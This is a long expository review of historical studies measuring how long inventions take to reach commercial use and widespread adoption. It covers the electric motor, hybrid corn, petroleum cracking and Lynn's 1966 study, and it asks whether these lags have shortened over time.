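# How long inventions take to reach widespread use, and whether the lag has shortened

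## What counts as invention, first sale and widespread use

After someone shows that a device works, years usually pass before anyone sells it, and more years, often decades, pass before most of the people or firms that could use it adopt it. Sociologists, economists and historians have measured these delays since the 1930s and asked whether they are getting shorter. The answer matters to anyone planning around a technology that is still a prototype, whether a reactor or an AI system.

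Any answer depends on two dates, a start and a finish, and somebody has to choose both. Take nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago showed in 1942 that a controlled chain reaction was possible. In 1958 the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate electricity commercially, and by the mid-1990s more than one hundred reactors supplied about 20% of American electricity. So nuclear power took 16 years, or nearly 40, or more than 50, and each figure is correct for its pair of dates. The energy researcher Arnulf Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, uses the case to separate three terms that go back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's work of the 1930s: invention, innovation and diffusion. With the idea that precedes them, that makes four:

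- Conception: someone has the idea of a device or process and can describe what it would do.
- Invention: someone demonstrates for the first time that it works at all.
- Innovation: someone sells it, or puts it to commercial use, for the first time.
- Diffusion: the innovation spreads among those who could use it.

Diffusion is a process rather than a single event, so a date for "widespread use" needs a threshold, such as a tenth, half or 90% of potential users. The path from idea to widespread use has three intervals: from idea to working device, from working device to first sale, and from first sale to widespread use. Studies that compare countries estimate a different interval, the adoption lag, which runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country, well before it is widely used there.

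The economic historian Paul David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, calls invention, innovation and diffusion the "classic tripartite scheme", but doubts that the stages separate cleanly. Many technologies are profitable only for some firms, or some departments within a firm, when they first reach the market. As engineers improve them, they become worth buying for more customers. Development therefore continues during diffusion, and the version most people end up using may differ a good deal from the one whose date marks the start of the lag.

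### The S-shaped curve and its growth duration

If one plots the share of users against time, the line usually looks like a stretched S. Growth is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again as few non-users remain. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here Y is the level of use in year t, L is the ceiling that use approaches, t₀ is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Each year the ratio of current use to the remaining room for growth is multiplied by e^k, which is a rise of about 17% when k = 0.16.

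Researchers often convert k into the growth duration, the number of years a technology's use takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Use reaches 10% of the ceiling when e^(−k(t − t₀)) equals 9, which happens at t = t₀ − ln(9)/k. Because the curve is symmetrical, use reaches 90% at t₀ + ln(9)/k. The growth duration is therefore 2 ln(9)/k, which equals ln(81)/k, or roughly 4.39/k. For k = 0.16, it is 27.5 years.

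At the same steepness, a technology takes about 29 years to go from 1% to 50%, slightly longer than it takes to go from 10% to 90%.

American canals follow the curve closely. Grübler fits a ceiling of about 4,000 miles, a midpoint in 1835 and a growth duration of 31 years. The ceiling is easy to know because the network peaked at 4,053 miles in 1851 and then shrank. For a technology that is still spreading, researchers have to guess the ceiling, and the guess can greatly affect how complete the spread looks. Cars replaced horses on American roads with a growth duration of only 12 years, and had done so by the 1930s. But the number of cars was then still far below its eventual level, and it kept rising long afterwards as people began to commute from suburbs and drive long distances.

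The growth duration also does not include the time between invention and the start of the curve. Two technologies with the same k can differ by fifty years in how long they take to get from invention to midpoint.

### The electric motor in American factories

Historians of technology study the electric motor more than almost any other invention, partly because the American census recorded factory power in detail. Its history also shows how much the choice of dates can change the measured lag.

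The electric motor has no single invention date. The battery (1800), the discovery that a current produces magnetism (1820) and the electromagnet (1825) made it possible. Doppelbauer's *The invention of the electric motor 1800-1854* describes how many inventors then worked on it in parallel, before it was settled whether a motor should rotate or push back and forth like a steam engine's piston. The German patent office, DPMA, lists a spinning wheel that Peter Barlow reportedly built around 1822, too weak for any use, and an 1834 machine by Moritz Hermann Jacobi that was perhaps the first practical motor. Also in 1834, the American Thomas Davenport built a battery-powered motor that, according to the US magnet laboratory National MagLab, ran a model train and some of the machines in his workshop. Barlow's wheel counts as the invention if a motor only has to work at all, but 1834 is the better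 date if it has to drive something.

The first commercial use is no easier to date. Davenport patented his motor in 1837, opened a workshop near Wall Street and printed a promotional newspaper on a press that the motor drove. The business failed because the batteries of the day were weak, bulky and unreliable, according to Wired's *Feb. 25, 1837*. If that counts as commercial use, the motor reached it three years after its invention but made little further commercial progress for decades.

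The motor lacked a good source of current. Warren Devine's chronology in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* lists a direct-current generator in 1870, a motor running from a generator in 1873 and Thomas Edison selling electricity in 1882. A factory probably first used a motor to drive machinery in 1883. Two years later Frank Sprague, who had worked for Edison, introduced the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors of more than one horsepower. By late 1886, 250 of them were at work in American cities, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

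Diffusion can be measured by electric motors' share of the horsepower capacity for driving factory machinery. By Devine's totals, that share was 0.3% in 1889, 4.8% in 1899, 24.7% in 1909, 53.1% in 1919 and 78.4% in 1929. The table gives the number of years between each plausible start date and each plausible finish date.

| Clock starts | First factory motor (1883) | About 5% of capacity (1899) | About half (1919) | Over three-quarters (1929) |
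|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow's wheel (about 1822) | 61 | 77 | 97 | 107 |
| Davenport's working motor (1834) | 49 | 65 | 85 | 95 |
| Davenport's patent and workshop (1837) | 46 | 62 | 82 | 92 |
| Motor run from a generator (1873) | 10 | 26 | 46 | 56 |
| First factory motor (1883) | – | 16 | 36 | 46 |
| About 5% of capacity (1899) | – | – | 20 | 30 |
| About half of capacity (1919) | – | – | – | 10 |

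The lag for the electric motor therefore ranges from 10 to 107 years. Popular accounts tend to choose one pair of start and end points without saying which. *Diffusion of New Technologies*, a blog synthesis, reports that motors took nearly two decades from their "demonstration" to reach 5% of American manufacturing, and another two decades to reach half. The second figure agrees with the census, but the first is correct only if the demonstration took place around 1880, more than forty years after Davenport ran his workshop machines.

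The growth duration also depends on how the curve is fitted. A logistic curve through the shares for 1899 and 1919, with a ceiling of 100%, has k of about 0.155 and a growth duration of 28 years. The shares for 1889 and 1899 would give 15 years, and those for 1919 and 1929 would give 38, because the spread slowed more than a logistic curve allows. Motors passed 10% shortly before 1904 and had reached only 86% by 1939, so going from 10% to 90% took more than 35 years, rather than the 15 that a curve fitted in 1899 would have predicted.

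Horsepower capacity is also an imperfect measure of use. A factory that gave each machine its own motor often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of one that drove the same machines as a group from a single motor, because each small motor had to meet its machine's peak demand. Some of the later rise in the motor's share of capacity therefore reflects the switch to individual motors rather than more work done by electricity.

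### Why the productivity gain came so late

Paul David's account centres on that change in use. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running. The first factories to buy large motors put a motor where the engine had been and kept everything else. Later factories split the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, which engineers called group drive. The shafts disappeared only with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor.

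In 1891 H. C. Spaulding described a printing house that could run each press from its own motor, with no shafts or belts, and within a few years the US Government Printing Office was doing it. But Devine finds that this arrangement, called unit drive, became the usual form of electric drive only after the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still comparing it with group drive in 1926.

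The main attraction was the freedom to redesign the building. Saving fuel mattered less, because energy for driving machines made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes, let in daylight and extend the plant without stopping it. Around 1900 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, put the typical increase in output at 20 or 30% or more from the same floor space, machines and workers. His figure rests on manufacturers' own reports, and firms for which the change had gone well were probably the keenest to report.

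David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute most of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked. Tearing down a serviceable steam-driven factory to build a better electric one did not pay. Cheap power from central stations also came late, and its real price fell substantially only after about 1914. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, they could design for unit drive from the start, often on a single storey. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of capital and labour had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. By this measure, the economic payoff came 36 to 46 years after the first factory motor.

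David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth after it has spread to more than half of output. Suppose the new method needs a fraction s less input per unit of output, and a share f of output uses it. Average input per unit is then 1 − sf, and productivity grows at the rate s·f′/(1 − sf), where f′ is the yearly change in f. On a logistic curve f′ is greatest when f is one half, but the shrinking denominator moves the peak in productivity growth a little later, to 54% if s is 0.3. The productivity surge of the 1920s began at about that point. David places the 50% crossing in the 1920s, though the horsepower totals already show it in 1919.

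It is less certain how much of the surge was due to the motor. The acceleration reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and capital productivity rose most where electrification had gone furthest. But mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. These changes gave employers other reasons to reorganise work. David and Wright treat electrification and the changes in the labour market as separate developments that came together in the same decade, and they reject a purely technological explanation. David had compared computers with electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and he warned against using the motor's curve to predict the computer's.

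### What the intervals leave out

The motor is a well-documented case because it succeeded. Grübler notes that most inventions never spread: more than a thousand American patents were taken out in the nineteenth century on devices to catch the sparks from steam locomotives, and none solved the problem, which ended when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. A study that includes only inventions that eventually spread is subject to survivor selection, and its average lag doesn't measure how likely an invention was to succeed. Recent samples can also miss slow cases, because inventions that take a long time to spread have not yet done so (right truncation).

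One interval can shorten without the others shortening. Sprague had 250 motors running within about a year and a half of introducing them, but electric motors did not supply half of factory power until more than thirty years later. Better laboratories or easier finance may bring a working device to market sooner without making existing factories wear out faster. Faster innovation can even slow adoption because, as David points out, buyers who expect a better model soon have reason to wait, for fear of owning obsolete equipment.

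## The first measured intervals, 1935 to 1962

Sociologists measured these intervals before economists did. William Ogburn, of the University of Chicago, wanted to know how far laws, families and governments fall behind changes in machinery, a delay he called cultural lag. His colleague Seabury Colum Gilfillan did much of the work of dating inventions. Ballandonne (2017), in *On Geniuses and Heroes*, describes Gilfillan's long struggle for academic recognition. Gilfillan was a museum curator in Chicago in the late 1920s, earned a Columbia doctorate in 1935, published two books from his thesis that same year, and was a research associate at the University of Chicago from 1941 to 1950. He collected dates even though he thought of an invention as a slow accumulation of small changes with no single moment of creation, which makes any date for it somewhat arbitrary.

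### Gilfillan's lists of inventions

In 1933 Ogburn and Gilfillan put the median time from an invention's origin to its commercial readiness at 33 years, with cases ranging from two years to several hundred. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) traces how Gilfillan then divided this interval into stages. In his 1935 book *The Sociology of Invention* and a 1937 chapter for a federal report, he used five points: the first thought of the invention, the first working model or patent, the first practical use, commercial success, and important use. The second point is close to invention in the sense used here. Innovation falls at the third or fourth, depending on whether the first practical use was commercial.

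To avoid choosing the cases himself, he took 19 inventions that readers of *Scientific American* had voted among the most useful of the quarter-century before 1913. Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, gives the average intervals:

- from first thought to first working machine or patent, 176 years
- from there to first practical use, 24 years
- from there to commercial success, 14 years
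- from there to important use, 12 years

The last three add up to 50 years. The averages are geometric means (the nth root of the product of n intervals), which give a single invention with an ancient origin less weight than an ordinary mean would. But adding geometric means understates the total time. If one invention spends 4 years in one stage and 16 in the next, and another spends 16 and then 4, the geometric mean of each stage is 8 years. The two stages then add up to 16 years, although both inventions took 20.

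Gilfillan checked the result against three other lists that he had drawn up for other purposes.

| Inventions | Interval | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 19 chosen by readers' vote | Working model or patent to commercial success | 38 (two geometric means added) |
| 75 that became prominent in 1900–1930 | Working model or patent to commercial success | 33 (median) |
| From a list of 209 non-military inventions, those begun before 1900 | First serious work to commercial success | 37 (median) |
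| Marine inventions, 1807–1926 | First plan to commercial success afloat | 90 (median) |

The first three figures agree well, but Gilfillan dated the inventions behind all of them, and the lists probably overlap. The choice of average also matters a great deal. The list of 209 has an arithmetic mean of 117 years, even after he moved every ancient date forward by nine centuries to leave out the Middle Ages. He regarded the 176 years from first thought to working model as very unreliable, and concluded from it only that people usually see the use of an invention long before they can build it.

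One group stood out. Among the inventions from after 1900 on the list of 209, the mean lag was only 9½ years. Gilfillan allowed that development might have speeded up a little, but he put most of the drop down to how he had made the list, which included only inventions that people recognised as important by 1935. An invention begun in 1910 could therefore appear on it only if it succeeded within 25 years. This is right truncation, noticed some decades before it became a standard worry. (He describes the group as inventions commercialised after 1900, but the explanation works only if they were also begun around then or later.)

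### The case for prediction

Ogburn directed the 1937 federal report *Technological Trends and National Policy*. In it, he argued that an invention needs "a quarter of a century more or less" to reach wide use, so most of the inventions that would change American life in the next generation already existed. Planners could therefore study those inventions and work out their social effects while there was still time to prepare, without having to guess what people would invent.

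Gilfillan's chapter argued that forecasters could predict the inventions themselves with a high average rate of success, because small inventions add up to trends that forecasters can extend, and because several devices often serve the same purpose. A forecaster who predicts that a purpose will be met can be right even if he picks the wrong device.

An American patent lasted 17 years, so with lags this long the pioneer's patent usually expired before the invention became profitable. Ogburn and Gilfillan concluded that inventors needed some other source of money.

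Godin notes that Ogburn admitted that many inventions die and that it is hard to tell which will succeed. This is a bigger problem for the argument than Ogburn acknowledged, because Gilfillan's lists include only inventions that succeeded. Gilfillan's 1964 book describes one that had not yet done so, a voice-operated writing machine. Someone seriously proposed it in 1892, the radio pioneer Reginald Fessenden had one partly working in 1907, and by 1916 another inventor's machine could write a legible line. Fifty years from Fessenden's device would put important use at about 1957, but in 1964 Gilfillan still listed the machine among the inventions the world was waiting for, with Bell Telephone Laboratories and MIT among those working on it. His averages could not include a device that had not yet reached important use.

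### Hybrid corn, district by district

Gilfillan had dated an invention's important use to a single year, but the economist Zvi Griliches measured how use spread. He studied hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing unlike parent lines and which yields more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed, one for each state and one for each of the smaller districts in which officials collected crop statistics. Three numbers described each curve: an origin (when the spread began), a slope (how fast it went) and a ceiling (the share at which it stopped). He could then try to explain each number separately.

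*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) presents the results for non-economists. Griliches defined the origin as the year a district first planted 10% of its corn land with hybrids. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The breeding method, the double cross, dates from 1918 at the latest, so hybrid corn took at least 18 years to reach 10% in the earliest districts and more than 30 in the later ones.

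Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn later partly because suitable seed reached them later. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases differ, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. This is why Griliches called hybrid corn "a new method of innovating." Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the districts where they could sell the most seed for the least extra breeding work. They generally came earlier to districts with denser corn acreage, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. State experiment stations also affected the timing, and hybrids moved north faster than south partly because Minnesota and Wisconsin started research early.

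The 10% mark reflects both when the seed arrived and how long the first farmers took to try it. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 10% of the ceiling takes 2.4 years with a slope of 1 and 4.8 years with a slope of 0.5, so districts with hesitant farmers will seem to have received the seed a couple of years later than they did. Griliches checked his dates against the year in which hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in local trials. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, so the order of the districts is reliable even if the exact years are less so.

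A slope of 1 means that hybrids went from 12% to 88% of their ceiling in four years, and a slope of 0.5 means they took eight. The corresponding growth durations are 4.4 and 8.8 years, compared with about 28 for the electric motor in American factories. Hybrids spread fastest in and around Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta.

Griliches explained the difference by profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so they added 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that grew 50 bushels, but only 3 or 4 on land that grew 20. Farms with more acres of corn gained more in total. A larger gain gives a farmer more reason to switch and is easier to notice. Almost all farmers first tried hybrids on only part of their land, and it takes fewer seasons of such a trial to notice ten extra bushels an acre than three. Profit also explained much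 of the variation in the ceilings. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota they had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because the seed didn't pay for itself on the poorer land.

Rural sociologists had explained adoption by farmers' education, income and social position. Griliches tried measures of living standards in his comparison of states, but they did not help explain the differences in adoption. He accepted that the sociologists' variables might well explain which farmers in a neighborhood adopted first. He also conceded that poor corn land and poor farmers are mostly found in the same places, so it is hard to tell from the figures whether hybrids spread slowly because they paid less or because farmers could afford less. His best evidence for the first explanation came from the western edge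 of the Corn Belt, where hybrids spread slowly even though the farmers were not especially poor and only the corn was.

### Imitation among firms

In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly firms in the coal, steel, brewing and railway industries adopted twelve important innovations after the first firm had used them.

His model starts from the firms that have not yet adopted. Suppose n firms could use an innovation and m of them already do. As m grows, the remaining firms can see that the thing works, and they face more competitors who have it. In the simplest version, the proportion of hold-outs that adopt in a given year rises in step with the share of firms already using it:

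dm/dt = φ · (m/n) · (n − m)

The solution is a logistic curve with steepness φ. Imitation alone therefore produces an S-shape, without assuming early and late types of manager. Mansfield made φ depend on the innovation's profitability and the size of the investment it needed. With n firms, the time from the first adopter to half the firms is ln(n − 1)/φ, or about 7.4 years for 20 firms and a φ of 0.4.

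The twelve cases fitted the model well, with faster imitation where the innovation was more profitable and the outlay smaller. Half the firms had adopted the innovation after about 1 year in the fastest case and about 15 years in the slowest. These figures are not directly comparable with the 36 years the electric motor took to go from its first factory installation to half of factory power, because Mansfield counted firms, and a firm can count as a user long before it has replaced most of its old equipment. He also measured from the first commercial use, which excludes the years of development before it.

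He also checked whether the more recent innovations had spread faster. They seemed to have done so, somewhat, but the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. With twelve innovations, several of them in industries that differed in other ways, he could have detected only a very large change over time.

### From invention to first sale

In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1962), John Enos, an economist at MIT, measured the interval before diffusion, from invention to first commercial operation. The median was 13 years for nine processes for cracking, or splitting, the heavy molecules in crude oil to make petrol.

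Enos warned that his choice of starting points was "quite arbitrary", and the oldest process, the Burton process, shows how much the choice can matter. Standard Oil of Indiana first ran it in 1913. Two English chemists had patented cracking under pressure in 1889, and William Burton and his assistant worked out their own version around 1910, so the lag is either 24 years or about 3. Enos counted both intervals, and did the same for another process with two plausible starting points. This gave him eleven intervals for nine processes, with a median of 11 years.

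For comparison, he collected 35 products and processes from other industries, choosing them because their dates were easy to find. He dated each invention from "the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form" and each innovation from the first commercial application or sale. The mean interval between the two was 13.6 years, with a standard deviation of 16.3 years. The refrigerant Freon took 1 year and the fluorescent lamp took 79.

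The mean is a poor measure of the typical interval. The median is 8 years, and 20 of the 35 inventions took 8 years or less. Three very slow ones, the fluorescent lamp, the gyro-compass (56 years) and the mechanical cotton picker (53 years), raise the mean, which falls to 9 years without them.

Enos had expected the intervals to follow a normal distribution. If an innovation consists of many separate steps, such as finding money, building a plant and hiring managers, and each takes a random time independent of the others, then the total time should be normally distributed. His intervals clearly were not. A normal distribution with his mean and standard deviation would give about a fifth of inventions a negative interval, which would mean they reached the market before they were invented. Either one or two of the steps account for most of the delay, or the steps are not independent, perhaps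 because inventions that are hard to finance also take longer at the other steps.

Enos offered only impressions of what shortens the interval, formed by "looking casually at the data". Mechanical innovations seemed quickest, followed by chemical and pharmaceutical ones, then electronic ones. The interval also seemed shorter when the inventor tried to bring the product to market himself than when he merely published the general idea. That pattern is plausible, but it doesn't show that inventors get things to market faster by staying involved. A person who starts a company probably already has something close to saleable, while Léon Foucault, whose 1852 work Enos took as the start of the gyro-compass, did not.

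Enos's findings about the years after the first sale are better supported. The first Burton plants used 56 man-hours for a given amount of transport fuel. Nine years of improvements had cut this to 9.1 by 1922. The process that replaced Burton's began at 12.3, worse than the improved Burton plants, and refiners then cut it to 4.4. Improving each process saved more than replacing it with the next, which supports Paul David's doubt that development ends where diffusion begins.

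### Whether the interval was shrinking

By 1962, most of the averages from invention to market were a decade or more, and individual cases ranged from a year to several centuries. The averages don't form a trend because each author started counting at a different point. For television, Gilfillan counted 70 years, from the first apparatus in 1877 to important use in about 1947, while Enos counted 22, from Vladimir Zworykin's work in 1919 to a commercial start in 1941. Gilfillan had picked fundamental inventions and looked for their earliest origins, whereas Enos wanted a version close to the one that sold. Gilfillan's 24 years from working model to first practical use and the geometric mean of Enos's 35 cases, about 9 years, are therefore not good evidence that the lag shrank by more than half in a generation.

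Enos didn't test his list for a trend, but his dates let readers group the cases by when each invention was made.

| Date of invention | Cases | Mean interval (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1705–1779 | 5 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 1852–1898 | 8 | 32.8 | 26 |
| 1900–1945 | 22 | 8.3 | 7.5 |

The interval falls by about three-quarters from the second row to the third, but the eighteenth-century lags in the first row were the shortest of all, so the table does not show a steady acceleration. Those five early cases are all spinning machines and steam engines, however, and are weak evidence about invention in general. The bigger problem, which Gilfillan had also met with his inventions from after 1900, is that the third row leaves out recent inventions that were slow to reach the market. The last product on the list to reach the market did so in 1953. An invention of the 1930s that took as long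 as the cotton picker would have gone on sale in the 1980s, too late for Enos to count it.

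## Lynn's shrinking lag and the studies that disagreed, 1966 to 1977

Enos had not looked for a trend in his list, but a study that did compare periods came out of an American argument about jobs. When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3% of the country's workers were unemployed. Over the next decade, unemployment was higher in each boom than in the one before, and some people blamed automation. A few predicted that machines would soon do nearly all work. The U.S. Senate's hearings on employment, published as *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), included a session that July on bills for a national commission on automation. Congress created the commission the next month.

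In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress concluded that weak demand, rather than faster technical change, had kept unemployment high. Congress had also asked about the pace of technological change. The Commission, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM, saw no direct way to measure that pace, so it used indirect measures. Output per man-hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%. To find out how long discoveries took to reach the market, the Commission relied mainly on a study that Frank Lynn had prepared for it.

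### Twenty innovations in two stages

Lynn (1966), in *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology*, examined 20 major innovations. His study covered fields from electronics, plastics and light metals to food, drugs and transport. He divided the years before the first sale into two stages:

- The incubation period starts with the basic discovery and the proof that the thing is technically feasible. It ends when commercial development begins.
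- Commercial development starts when someone recognises the commercial potential and commits money to a reasonably clear commercial goal. It ends when the product or process comes into use.

Together the two stages cover roughly the interval from invention to innovation. *A Survey of Satellite Power Stations* (Bloomquist, 1976), a report for the American government's energy research agency, drew on Lynn's study ten years later. It explains that little or nothing concrete may happen during incubation, because other elements are still missing and nobody can yet see how to make money from the discovery.

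The table gives the average for each group of innovations. The rows for periods, markets and funding come from the Commission, and the last row from Bloomquist.

| Group | Incubation (years) | Commercial development (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Consumer market | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Industrial market | 28 | 6 | 34 |
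| Private money | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Federal money | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| All 20 | 19 | 7 | 26 |

These averages also imply roughly how many innovations were in each group. If c of the 20 were consumer innovations, then 13c + 28(20 − c) must equal 20 × 19, so c is 12. The same calculation for funding gives about 12 privately funded innovations and 8 federally funded ones. An even split across the three periods, with six or seven innovations in each, fits the averages well, but some less even splits would too.

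Lynn also studied how innovations spread after their first sale. According to the Commission, he found that diffusion sped up considerably from the early twentieth century to the interwar years, but only slightly after 1945. Consumer innovations were developed and spread nearly twice as fast as industrial ones.

### Where the fall comes from

The total fell by 23 years between the earliest period and the latest, with incubation accounting for 21 of those years and commercial development for 2. The Commission wrote that every step had accelerated, but commercial development rose from 7 years to 8 before falling to 5. The Commission's text mentions the 7 and the 5, but the 8 appears only in the table.

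So nearly the whole result depends on the date Lynn gave to each basic discovery. His chronology for television, which Bloomquist reprints, starts the incubation period in 1907 with a patented receiver. Commercial development begins in 1929 and commercial broadcasting in 1941, for a total of 34 years. Gilfillan had counted 70 years for television and Enos 22. Lynn put Paul Nipkow's 1884 scanning system under basic research, although it could already transmit still pictures. His total would have been 57 years if he had started the count in 1884.

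Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, offer an even wider choice of starting dates. The chronology in Bloomquist begins their incubation in 1930, with a patent for controlling machine tools by punched cards. The US Air Force paid for development from 1948, and the first commercial machines appeared in 1955, so incubation lasted 18 years and commercial development 7. But Joseph Marie Jacquard had patented a punched-card weaving machine in 1804, and an American inventor named Scheyer had patented a cloth cutter controlled by a perforated paper roll in 1916. Counting from Scheyer's patent would add 14 years to the incubation and raise the average for the seven post-war inventions from 9 years to 11. Counting from Jacquard's would add 126 years and raise the average to 27.

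Lynn's starting points are reasonable. Jacquard's loom could not cut metal, and it makes sense to start the chronology for the electronic computer in 1929 rather than with Charles Babbage's designs of the 1820s. But a comparison across periods is valid only if he applied the same standard for starting points in all of them. If he traced the older innovations back to a first scientific demonstration and the newer ones only to a first working version of the same product, the lag would seem to shrink even if it had not.

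Incubation times varied widely among the post-war innovations. The two with chronologies, the computer and the machine tool, spent 17 and 18 years in incubation, about twice the average for the period. If there were seven innovations in that group, the other five must have averaged about six years. According to the Commission's note to the table, commercial development of all 20 innovations began between 1885 and 1950. If that is right, the row for 1945–1964 covers only innovations whose commercial development began within about five years of the end of the war.

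Chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Enos's 35 intervals had a standard deviation of 16.3 years. If Lynn's totals varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two groups of seven would be 16.3 × √(1/7 + 1/7), or 8.7 years. The drop from 37 years to 14 is 2.6 times that, which would rarely happen by chance. The drops from 37 to 24 and from 24 to 14 are only 1.5 and 1.1 times the standard error, so either could easily be chance. Lynn's figures are therefore better evidence for a difference between the start and the middle of the century than for a steady acceleration.

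A change in the kind of innovation is harder to rule out. Industrial innovations took 14 years longer than consumer ones on average, so a sample that went from all industrial to all consumer would show a 14-year fall even if neither kind had become faster. The actual change must have been smaller, because the post-war innovations included computers and machine tools, neither of which was a consumer good at the time. If the share of consumer goods rose from two in seven to five in seven, the shift would account for 6 years of the fall.

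Funding raises the same problem. Federally funded innovations took an average of 12 years less than privately funded ones, but the government probably funded few innovations before 1920. The averages alone don't show whether federal money shortened the lag or whether federally funded innovations were quicker because most of them came later. The entire difference was in the incubation period, since commercial development averaged 7 years for both groups. This is roughly what one would expect if the government helped mainly by committing money sooner, because Lynn defines incubation as ending when money is committed.

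### The Commission's reading and its ten-year rule

The Commission published the outside studies without endorsing any of them, and warned that no small number of case studies could settle the matter. It presented Lynn's results alongside Mansfield's much weaker evidence that innovations were spreading faster. Overall, it believed that technological change had sped up in recent decades, but without a sharp break, and that a break was unlikely in the next ten years.

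It also thought that the shrinking lag agreed with the productivity figures. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose people make r discoveries a year and each takes L years to reach the market. The number on the market by year t is the number discovered by year t − L, so the number arriving each year is

r × (1 − dL/dt)

where dL/dt is the yearly change in the lag. If the lag is constant, r discoveries arrive each year whether it is 37 years or 14. More arrive only while the lag is getting shorter. A fall of 23 years spread over about fifty years would raise the yearly number by 46%, and the increase would disappear once the lag stopped falling. Lynn's trend could thus explain a period of faster productivity growth, but so could better education and more investment, both of which the Commission mentions.

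The 1966 report derived a forecasting rule from these lags. Major discoveries, according to the report, may wait as long as 14 years for even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another 5 before they have a large effect on the economy. It therefore seemed safe to conclude that most discoveries that would matter within ten years were already "at least in a readily identifiable stage of commercial development." Lynn's post-war average was 5 years of commercial development followed by 5 years of spread, so an innovation that nobody was yet paying to develop in 1966 would typically come too late to matter by 1976. Ogburn had made the same argument in 1937 with a lag of a quarter of a century.

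Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, fit the rule. Lynn's chronology, as Bloomquist reprints it, dates the first commercial deliveries of integrated-circuit computers to 1965, so an observer in 1966 could easily have found them. By the late 1970s a U.S. Senate subcommittee was contrasting the record of the semiconductor and computer industries with a general retreat from risky innovation elsewhere.

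The microprocessor, a whole central processor on one chip, is less clear. Intel began work on one in 1969 and put it on sale in 1971, so it was not in commercial development in 1966. It counts against the rule only if it was a separate discovery rather than an improvement to the integrated circuit, and most of its economic effect came after 1976 anyway. Genetic engineering fits the rule more clearly. *How Is Science Done?*, a textbook chapter with a table of such lags, dates the conception of making drugs with recombinant DNA to 1972 and its realisation to 1982. A forecaster in 1966 would have missed it without being wrong about the next ten years.

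Under this rule, most technologies that will soon matter are already in development, but it doesn't follow that most technologies in development will soon matter. The Commission's introduction lists the supersonic airliner as an example of technological change. Governments and manufacturers were spending heavily on it in 1966, but ten years later it had had almost no economic effect.

Planners nevertheless used average lags to predict when particular projects would be completed. The satellite power stations that Bloomquist surveyed would collect energy in orbit and send it to Earth as microwaves. They needed at least four earlier innovations: much better solar cells, a launcher for heavy loads, a way to transmit power by microwave, and large structures in space. The average time from conception to realisation was 19 years in a table of ten past innovations. Bloomquist assumed that the four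 earlier innovations would be developed in parallel over 19 years and that the station itself would take another 19, so it would start operating around 2015. No such station was supplying power in 2015. The average was also subject to survivorship bias, because all ten innovations in the table had succeeded.

### Lists without a trend

Other researchers collected lags in the 1970s and found no acceleration. In 1977, Klein's *From Invention to Commercialization* brought several of their lists together. Klein, director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto, wanted to supply facts for the debate over how long patents should last. He set out to support James Bright's claim that innovation usually takes at least ten years and that 25 years is not unusual.

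Klein's main evidence on change over time was a 1973 study from the research organisation Battelle, by Globe, Levy and Schwartz. It traced nine innovations from first conception to first realisation.

| Innovation | Conception | Realisation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |
| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
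| Electrophotography | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
| Videotape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |
| Oral contraceptive | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |

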